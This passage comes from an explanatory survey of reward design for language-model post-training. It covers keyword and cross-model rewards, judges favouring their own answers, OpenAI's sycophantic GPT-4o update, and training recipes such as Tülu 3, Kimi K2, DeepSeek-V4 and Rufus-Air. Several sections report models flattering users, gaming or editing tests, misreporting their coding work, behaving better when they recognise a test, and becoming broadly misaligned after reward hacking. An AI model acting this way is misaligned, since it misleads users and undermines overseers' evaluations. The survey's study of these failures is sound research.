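| Preference reward model | 32.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Keywords and style checks | 33.6 | 54.9 | 47.8 | 54.6 |

The keyword reward beat the preference reward model by only about a point on the two chat benchmarks, too small a difference to show which is better. It had a clear lead on following explicit instructions, much as the checklists did. Imitating the reference answers did nearly as well on chat as any of the rewards, which suggests that much of the useful information was in GPT-4o-mini's answers. Those answers already reflected human preferences, because GPT-4o-mini had undergone preference training.

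The keyword reward is verifiable in the narrow sense that a program computes it and always gets the same result. The program checks how closely a response resembles one of a few references, so a cold letter of condolence could score well if it contained all the right keywords.

The method combines easily with ordinary RLVR. Trained on an even mix of mathematics and open-ended prompts, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks. When the preference reward model scored the open-ended half instead, the averages were 50.4 and 28.2.

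### Using another model's expectations as the reward

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses no criteria or reference answers. It rewards a response for being likely under a second language model, usually from a different family. Each token's reward is the log of the probability that the second model assigns to it. Other label-free methods reward the model being trained for confident or consistent outputs, which can reinforce its own mistakes.

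The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows where this leads. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the second model, written other(y), then

opt(y) = ref(y) × other(y)^(1/β) / Z

At β = 0.5, if one response is twice as likely as another under the second model, its probability relative to the other rises fourfold in the policy. Training therefore moves the policy toward responses that are likely under the second model, and with a very small penalty, toward the most likely one. The actual method compares rewards token by token, so the formula gives only the general direction.

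The policies had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the second model was usually one of Google's small instruction-tuned Gemma models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses. The trained policies beat their starting models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The baselines included a version of OLMo 2 trained with DPO, but no preference reward model. The new method started from the same SFT model as the DPO version and won 44.0% of comparisons with it. Gorbett and Shirazi call that a match, though the DPO model was slightly better.

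A control run suggests that part of the gain had little to do with quality. When the second model had random weights, and so contained no information about language, the trained policy still beat its starting model 55.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% when the second model was the best of the trained ones. The rest of the gain probably comes from copying a better model. Copying avoids collecting new labels, but the Gemma model had already been trained on other people's data to answer as an assistant should. Copying also gives the policy no obvious way to surpass the model it imitates, and presumably favours stock phrases of condolence over an unusual but apt one.

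### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may favour answers like its own if it is the same model as the policy or closely related to it. Such judges are common, and Kimi K2, for instance, grades its own responses in part of its training.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models on criteria with a known correct verdict. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passed if GPT-5 had written it as it was if an unrelated model had. Since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, this ratio compares two small error rates. The bias was weaker on IFEval's simple instructions, where it was statistically clear for only two models. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, it shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalise a fault, which rubrics need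 more of, were more vulnerable than those that reward a merit. A vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Rewriting the rubric is unlikely to do much to reduce AI judges' bias toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and seven still did so without a rubric. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names wouldn't fix it either.

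Some of this bias cancels out during training. GRPO compares responses from the same policy, so if a judge adds the same bonus to all of them, subtracting the group average removes it. This doesn't remove any extra credit for the responses that sound most like the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting different models' answers in a uniform style reduced self-preference, so judges probably respond partly to style, and a policy could gain reward by sounding like its judge.

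The bias would not cancel if a judge compared its own work with a person's, and the person's work may well be better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a developer used a judge with this bias to choose between human-written examples and model samples for the next round of training, it could discard the better ones.

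## Failures seen in deployed models under each kind of reward

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which reward they had used. Deployed models have usually been trained with a mix of demonstrations, preference rewards and verifiable rewards, and developers rarely disclose the full mix. A failure in a product is therefore good evidence that the problem occurs in real use, but it seldom shows which stage of training caused it. The most informative cases are those where the developer explained what it had changed.

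### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave such an explanation after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of its extravagant praise, including congratulations to someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

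OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined reward signals for whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

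Adding a new reward can make a model more flattering even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the starting model finds the two equally likely. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the candid reply about 20 times as often. If user ratings then add 0.25 to the flattering reply, the candid reply's lead falls to 0.05 and it is only 1.6 times as likely. If they add 0.5 instead, the flattering reply becomes about seven times as likely as the candid one. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the rewards.

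Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that labellers make. A labeller follows written instructions and compares responses to someone else's request. A ChatGPT user rates a single response, often about their own plans or feelings, and may already hold the belief that a sycophantic response supports. The crowdworkers in the laboratory studies of sycophancy did not hold the beliefs at issue. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, an author of the InstructGPT paper who has since left OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

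The thumbs reward is a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not report a training run that left out only the thumbs reward, so people outside the company can't tell how much of the failure it caused.

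OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The automated evaluations found no problems, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because the new reward had trained the model to be liked. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

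Human judgement was thus both a likely cause of the problem and the only warning of it before launch. The users reacted to single responses, while the testers spent a long time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some users and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also said that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

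### Coding models that pass the tests without doing the task

Coding models can exploit loopholes in a verifier by writing code that handles only the tested cases, or by changing the tests. A user who trusts the passing tests may not discover the problem until the program runs on real data.

Developers measure this partly with tasks that have no legitimate solution, so any apparent success must come from a shortcut. Anthropic (2025) included a set of these in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives more recent rates.

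| Test and instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model took shortcuts less often in every row, but it still took them on a fifth of the coding problems when told not to. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6's rate was higher with a similar instruction than without one. All these tasks were designed to encourage shortcuts, whereas ordinary tasks can usually be solved without them.

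Later results depend heavily on what the test measures. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries of its own coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the same week, Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported record cheating by the model when the security company Endor Labs tested it on 200 real tasks in fixing software vulnerabilities. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists 38 confirmed cases. The two findings are compatible, since a model can take a shortcut and then describe it accurately.

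*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an early outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. On a benchmark that the author's group is developing, the model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. In those remaining cases, the model described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered, though the cases at first looked like grader mistakes. It also exploited a flawed grader on a task from another benchmark. After only a couple of days' work, the author tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

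The same post suggests why the average fell. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate dropped to 7% when the author added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author tried only the most "telling" of the prompt changes from an earlier post, in an environment built to tempt the model, so the size of the drop may not be typical. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of cheating will be lower than its rate in use.

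Anthropic's measurements give some support to this concern. In 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

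None of these rates isolates the effect of RLVR. A verifier with loopholes directly rewards a program that only appears to work, but a preference reward could also encourage a model to falsely report that the program is finished, since that may please a labeller who doesn't run it. The evidence that training with verifiers leads models to game tests comes mainly from training experiments, such as Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which a policy learned to pass simple tests with faulty programs.

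### From gaming tests to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to exploit a verifier may also behave worse on unrelated tasks, as Anthropic reported in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. If RLVR can cause this, a loophole in a coding test could affect how the model behaves in conversation as well as the code it writes.

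*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple, openly available training environment. The researchers did four or five reinforcement learning runs in each setting and tested the final models for misaligned behaviour. Without countermeasures, models that had learned to exploit the reward became more misaligned.

Training in robust environments, where the loopholes are closed and the model has less chance to learn the habit, reduced the effect. So did inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly allow or request the shortcut. One explanation is that taking an allowed shortcut doesn't defy the user, so reinforcing it doesn't reinforce a general disregard for what people want.

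In a third approach, which failed, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents meant to override the association between reward hacking and other misbehaviour. The model's answers suggested that it had absorbed the new belief, yet learning to exploit the reward still made it more misaligned. Synthetic documents could steer what the model learned by introducing a new association, but not by replacing an existing one. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it.

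*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until some feature of the context triggers it, so a remedy that works in tests may not have removed it. Closing the loophole is the most direct remedy, because the model is then never rewarded for exploiting it. But someone has to find the loophole first, and a passing score doesn't reveal it.

### Why a right-or-wrong score pays for guessing

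A verifier can also encourage bad behaviour when it works exactly as intended. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected score for guessing is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why models still state plausible falsehoods, or hallucinate, after post-training. The paper mainly criticizes benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones it examines grade this way and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to train a model that guesses.

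The arithmetic is the same when the score is a training reward. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight responses to one question, three say "I don't know", one guesses correctly and four guess wrongly. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven responses get −0.4 each. The five guesses average +0.2, so the update favours guessing over "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. The table shows the expected score for answering. "I don't know" scores 0 in every column.

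| Chance of being right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −7.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A program can apply this penalty as easily as it can check an answer, so the incentive to guess comes from a particular scoring rule, not from verifiable rewards in general. The penalty works best for questions with a single factual answer. When writing a biography, a model that is unsure may do best to leave out a date, hedge one sentence or ask which person the user meant, and a score with only three outcomes can't distinguish between these responses.

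Hallucination also begins in pretraining, before any reward is applied. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Post-training can then make the model more likely to answer "I don't know" or more likely to guess.

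### Whether human feedback encourages bluffing

Diogo Almeida, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, blames RLHF for the guessing. In *Jev CEO* (2026), a talk he gave before his company launched its Jev model, he argues that a reward model can easily detect and penalise visible doubt, so a policy that lacks the answer learns to produce whatever looks right. In Huxiu's *对话Jev创始人* (2026), an interview in Chinese, he adds that RLHF narrows a model's range of answers until their probabilities no longer reflect how likely each is to be correct. He doesn't see RLVR as the solution, because he thinks it suits only benchmarks with checkable answers.

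Almeida has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs Typesafe, which promotes its own training method, "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", as an alternative to both. He presented no training algorithm or reliability results in the talk, and he concedes that Jev's calibration still has clear room for improvement.

InstructGPT hedged too much and made things up less often than GPT-3, which is evidence against the strongest version of his claim. Preference training can evidently make a model express more doubt or less, depending on what labellers reward. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which RLHF, AI feedback and DPO reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

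Whether human feedback rewards bluffing depends largely on whether the labeller can check the answer. A labeller who can check will probably rank a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. If each step in that ranking is worth 1 point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores on average 0.6 points less than "I don't know", the same as with the 1-point penalty in the table. A labeller who can't check may prefer any plausible answer to "I don't know". The model is then rewarded for bluffing even when its answer is certain to be wrong, whereas a right-or-wrong verifier would give it nothing.

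John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and an InstructGPT author, has suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model the limits of its knowledge. According to The Decoder, the reward models of the time were poorly suited to this because even a careful ranking shows which answer is better but not how much more correct it is.

### Hallucination in current reasoning models

Reasoning helps a model avoid errors when it can work out the answer for itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the model never learned. A search engine might find it, but if the search fails, a model scored only on right or wrong answers still does better by guessing than by saying it doesn't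 know.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the post accompanying the paper, reported that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but still had some. Hallucination therefore did not get worse overall in that product, despite RLVR's incentive to guess. The comparison doesn't isolate RLVR's effect, because the models differed in more than their rewards.

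It is harder to judge how much newer models have improved. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on an internal hallucination benchmark. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the system card gave barely any details of this test, not even the number of questions. Without the questions and the scoring rule, a reader can't tell whether a lower hallucination rate comes from more correct answers, more "I don't know" responses or easier questions.

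## What published training recipes do

Some developers publish the stages they used to train a chat model, and a few publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. These recipes show which reward the developers chose for open-ended requests, when they used it in training, and whose judgement it was based on.

### Tülu 3

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute published the training recipe that gave RLVR its name. It has three stages: SFT on about 939,000 prompts, DPO on about 354,000 preference pairs, and RLVR.

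The researchers collected four responses to each prompt from a pool of models. For some added prompts, one response came from their own SFT model. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. People contributed mainly to the SFT data, which included conversations by volunteers, examples by paid experts and 100,000 real exchanges between users and GPT-4.

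Each cell in the table gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| Model size | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12.4, 33.5, 34.5 | 31.5, 42.0, 43.7 | 93.1, 87.2, 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 26.3, 49.6, 49.8 | 53.7, 62.3, 63.0 | 94.4, 89.0, 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 30.4, 49.8, 51.4 | 63.4, 59.9, 67.3 | 87.7, 85.5, 86.7 |

The preference stage added between 19 and 23 points on AlpacaEval, while RLVR added at most 2. The RLVR prompts were mathematics problems and requests with checkable constraints, so the difference reflects the choice of prompts as well as the reward. AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model, and may rate answers in some of the same ways as GPT-4o.

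The preference stage also produced most of the improvement in mathematics, except in the largest model, where it lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. The preference stage made models of every size less safe by the researchers' own measure, although none of GPT-4o's four ratings specifically covered safety.

### Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task together. Verifiers scored mathematics, logic and code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 wrote several responses and then acted as a critic, comparing them in pairs.

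The critic used three sets of rubrics. The core set rewards clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. A second set, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbids opening with praise for the user or the question and forbids explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction. The critic could weigh most of these criteria against the preferences it had first learned during SFT from a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so Moonshot still relied on human preferences even though it had removed the separate reward model.

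Moonshot also kept training the critic while the policy improved, using responses to problems with verifiable answers. On these problems, a verifier can show when the critic has preferred the wrong solution. Moonshot wanted the resulting accuracy to carry over to subjective tasks. That seems plausible for spotting errors of fact or logic in an essay, but it is harder to see how training on mathematics would help a critic tell a kind letter from a cold one.

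Moonshot acknowledges that its rules may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer. Crowdworkers' preference for assertive answers can have the same effect, but here the bias comes partly from written rules, which a developer can read and change.

In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena, the highest of any open model, based on more than 3,000 votes. That ranking doesn't show how much the self-critique contributed.

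### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek had used a conventional reward model for R1's general requests, but only briefly, because of reward hacking. For V4, released in April 2026, it stopped using reward models that output only a number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a "generative reward model" for tasks that are hard to verify. This is a language model that uses a rubric to reason about a response before scoring it. The policy itself serves as this model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer.

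DeepSeek says this required "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't say how many or what the annotators judged. It calls the scoring highly robust, but the description doesn't compare it with an ordinary reward model or say how long a policy can train against the new reward model before exploiting it. Because the judge and the policy are the same network, the judge may also favour its own habits, as other models do when they grade themselves.

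V4 also differs in how its stages fit together. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning on its own field, such as mathematics or coding. It then merged them by on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those of the specialists. The loss is

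loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(π ‖ teacherᵢ)

where π is the student and wᵢ is the weight given to specialist i. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also amounts to minimising a divergence of this form, with the best policy for the reward in the teacher's place. A specialist that has learned from a rubric or preference reward can therefore pass on what it learned without anyone computing that reward again. Since the student learns from its own text, the method also avoids the mismatch that weakens ordinary imitation.

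Separate training should also limit the harm from a flawed reward, because a writing specialist that learns to exploit its judge can't damage the mathematics specialist. That behavior could still reach the student during the merge.

DeepSeek still relied on people to evaluate the model's work on open-ended tasks, because automatic metrics usually miss the nuances of a good response. That is also a reason for caution about using an automatic reward for the same kind of work. In a blind comparison on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, from 13 industries, annotators judged V4-Pro's work better than or equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6 63% of the time. V4-Pro sometimes missed formatting instructions and was weaker at condensing long texts.

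### Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of where a preference stage belongs in training. The Amazon team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it in eight stages, each continuing from the one before, and bought no new human labels.

The SFT stage used 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, many of them written by other companies' models. After this stage alone, the model beat GLM-4.5-Air, the official chat model built from the same base, on competition mathematics and single-turn instruction following. Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed.

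| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checkers | GPQA Diamond | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Program tests | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a judge with rubrics | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
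| Coding agent | Program tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | A judge comparing final answers | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Preference reward model | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could game the reward, placing weaker rewards later so that the policy had less time to exploit them. Instruction following seems to be an exception, since it came third among these stages but relied partly on a judging model. The researchers reasoned that the policy already came close to doing what this stage required, which left little room for gaming, and they saw no serious reward hacking in this stage.

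In the search stage, the policy at first received a bonus for putting an answer in the required box. It learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so the researchers removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A model could still make two pointless searches and then answer from memory, so the researchers read transcripts to check for this.

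They also changed GRPO for this stage because the judge was inconsistent. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which hides how much the responses' scores differ. Suppose one response in a group of 16 earns partial credit of 0.1 and the rest earn nothing. Its advantage is 3.75, the same as for a fully correct answer worth 1. Partial credit given by mistake can therefore influence training as much as a correct answer. In a paired test, the version without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions during training, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the usual version. The same problem could arise with any judge that gives graded scores, including one that marks essays.

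#### The preference stage

By the end of the search stage, the model's responses had grown longer but not proportionally more useful, and no stage had explicitly checked them for harmful or incoherent content. The last stage was meant to fix both problems. Chang and colleagues call it RLHF, although no person judged any of the policy's responses. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, the public reward model family that Yin and colleagues used in their controlled experiments.

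The prompts came from the conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had with its assistant in 2022. The researchers discarded the old responses and preference labels, and the policy wrote new responses for the reward model to score. They arrived at this choice after several failures:

- Training on all the Anthropic prompts clearly damaged coding and instruction following. The researchers then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, which left 75,815 of about 112,000.
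- A more varied set of prompts, HelpSteer3, was too hard for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complex constraints or tool use were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't tell whether a response had met the requirements.

These failures suggest that developers should limit a preference reward to prompts its reward model can judge, even if that means using simpler ones.

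To discourage padding, the researchers penalized responses that were too long and had a positive score, subtracting more as length increased. A long response that scored 8 would lose some of that, while one that scored −2 would stay at −2. The cut-off at zero is a practical choice, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores and so gives zero no special meaning.

The RLHF stage was short, and the released model comes from its 29th iteration. On Arena-Hard v2, the win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. The gain on hard prompts was smaller partly because the model had less room to improve, as it was already far ahead of the official GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 55.0. Even after RLHF, it still trailed GLM-4.5-Air in creative writing, 53.0 to 60.3. Chang and colleagues have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

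They found that RLHF had few side effects. Scores on the benchmarks they tracked during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, rose from 80.0 to 80.7. The score on Seal-0, a small set of difficult search questions, fell from 54.0 after the search stage to 51.4 in the final model, and RLHF was the only stage in between. But the other two search benchmarks hardly changed, so the drop may be noise.

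A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the Arena-Hard responses, and Chang and colleagues did not report a human comparison. They also monitored the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, which could have influenced their choice of checkpoint. They did not test RLHF earlier in the order or try V4's method of merging specialists. They report that their order worked but do not claim it is the best.

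### Whose judgement the recipes use

The table puts these recipes beside that of DeepSeek-R1.

| Recipe | Stages | Reward for open-ended requests | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | None; DPO learns directly from pairs | GPT-4o's ratings |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT and RL, twice | Reward model, for the last 400 steps | DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on 66,000 pairs |
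| Kimi K2 (2025) | SFT, then RL with verifiers and self-critique | The model's own comparisons, guided by rubrics | Public and in-house preference data; rubrics written by Moonshot |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SFT and RL for each specialist, then distillation | Generative reward model with rubrics | The model itself, plus a small set of human annotations |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | SFT, six RL stages, RLHF | Public reward model with a length penalty | The preference data used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 |

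None of these developers relied only on verifiers for a general-purpose model, and none reports buying new human comparisons on a scale close to InstructGPT's. They used language models as judges or reused preferences that others had collected. Doing without new human labels is therefore the proposal for replacing RLHF that is closest to ordinary practice, at least among developers who publish.

It is much harder to tell how companies train the best-known chat models. When Tülu 3 came out, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, according to Lambert and colleagues. Chang and colleagues complain that even technical reports on open models often describe post-training in no more detail than a system card, leaving out what another team would need to repeat it. OpenAI did not say how many human labels it used, even in its unusually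 informative explanation of the GPT-4o failure.

Official documentation can be vague even when a company has published a long technical report. In its model documentation for V4, DeepSeek (2026) says that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may be based on what users typed. This confirms that people contribute to the training data, but DeepSeek doesn't specify whether they wrote a handful of the examples or most of them. Saying that a model was trained with human feedback is similarly vague, since it could mean a million new comparisons or an old reward model used for a few dozen steps.

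The recipes are good evidence that developers still find a preference stage worthwhile, but weaker evidence that a chat model needs one. Developers borrow from each other's recipes and measure success partly with benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, on which a preference reward has an obvious advantage. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without the preference stage, give both versions the same amount of further training on everyday prompts, and ask people which they prefer.

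The preference stage also takes fewer resources than it used to. Rufus-Air's SFT took about 13 days on 512 GPUs, whereas its preference stage used a free reward model, prompts from 2022 and 29 iterations of training. With so little required, a developer might keep the stage for a modest improvement in writing, even if the model would be quite usable without it.

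## Arguments over whether human judgement can be removed in principle

Whether developers could ever do without human judgement depends largely on whether people's approval is a proxy for something a program could measure directly. This question is separate from any practical reasons they have for keeping a preference stage.

### Go trained on opinion and Go trained on winning

In August 2024, a month before OpenAI presented o1, Karpathy argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that RLHF hardly counts as reinforcement learning. He contrasted it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned from a reward for winning games of Go and beat the best human players.

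Karpathy argues that training AlphaGo by RLHF would fail. Developers would show people pairs of board positions and ask which they liked better, fit a reward model to perhaps 100,000 such choices, and train the program to make moves leading to positions that the model scored highly. He objects that people's sense of a good position is a poor substitute for winning, and that the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model overrates because they are unlike anything in its training data. Similarly, a chat model can learn to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" and get excellent scores. Developers can add such examples to the reward model's training data, but the chat model will then find others, so they have to stop training it after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

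These two reasons support different conclusions. The first is an objection to human judgement, and it applies only if there is a real objective behind that judgement, such as winning in Go. The second is an objection to the learned reward model, and it would apply even if the developer's only goal were to satisfy human taste. For example, a reward model trained on which jokes people find funny could still overrate nonsense that nobody would laugh at.

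Karpathy thought RLHF helped, partly because picking a good response is easier than writing one, and he did not propose dropping it. He also saw no objective reward for many ordinary requests, such as summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke, or rewriting Java code in Python. Two of these now look largely checkable. A program can run the Java and Python versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, and an agent can try the installation and see whether it works. Summaries and jokes are still much harder to check.

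By 2026 Karpathy was more optimistic. In the edited transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he says almost everything can be made verifiable "to some extent", and suggests using a council of language models to judge writing. By the standard of his 2024 post, however, such a council would be another "vibe check", because it would score writing by what the judges like. He also says models still write code that works but is bloated and awkward, perhaps because training doesn't reward aesthetics, or doesn't reward them well enough.

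His case would be much stronger if someone trained a policy on writing for as long as policies are trained on mathematics, and readers kept preferring the later versions. It would count against his case if policies learned to game every proposed reward for writing after a short run.

### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo. Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the paper's idea, with a reported seed round of about one billion dollars, according to *Learning from experience* (2026).

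Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its effects, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy whose merits the expert fails to recognise. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results, and a health assistant's could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. To show what this approach can achieve, they cite AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system.

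Grounded rewards can also come from people. Silver and Sutton suggest asking a user whether a cake tasted good, instead of asking an expert to judge the recipe. Both are human judgements, but only the user's is based on tasting the cake. Suppose people who only read two recipes choose the familiar one four times out of five, while people who eat both cakes choose the unusual one three times out of five. If a model starts out equally likely to suggest either, then at β = 1, training on the readers' choices would lead it to suggest the familiar cake 80% of the time, and training on the eaters' choices would lead it to suggest the unusual one 60% of the time.

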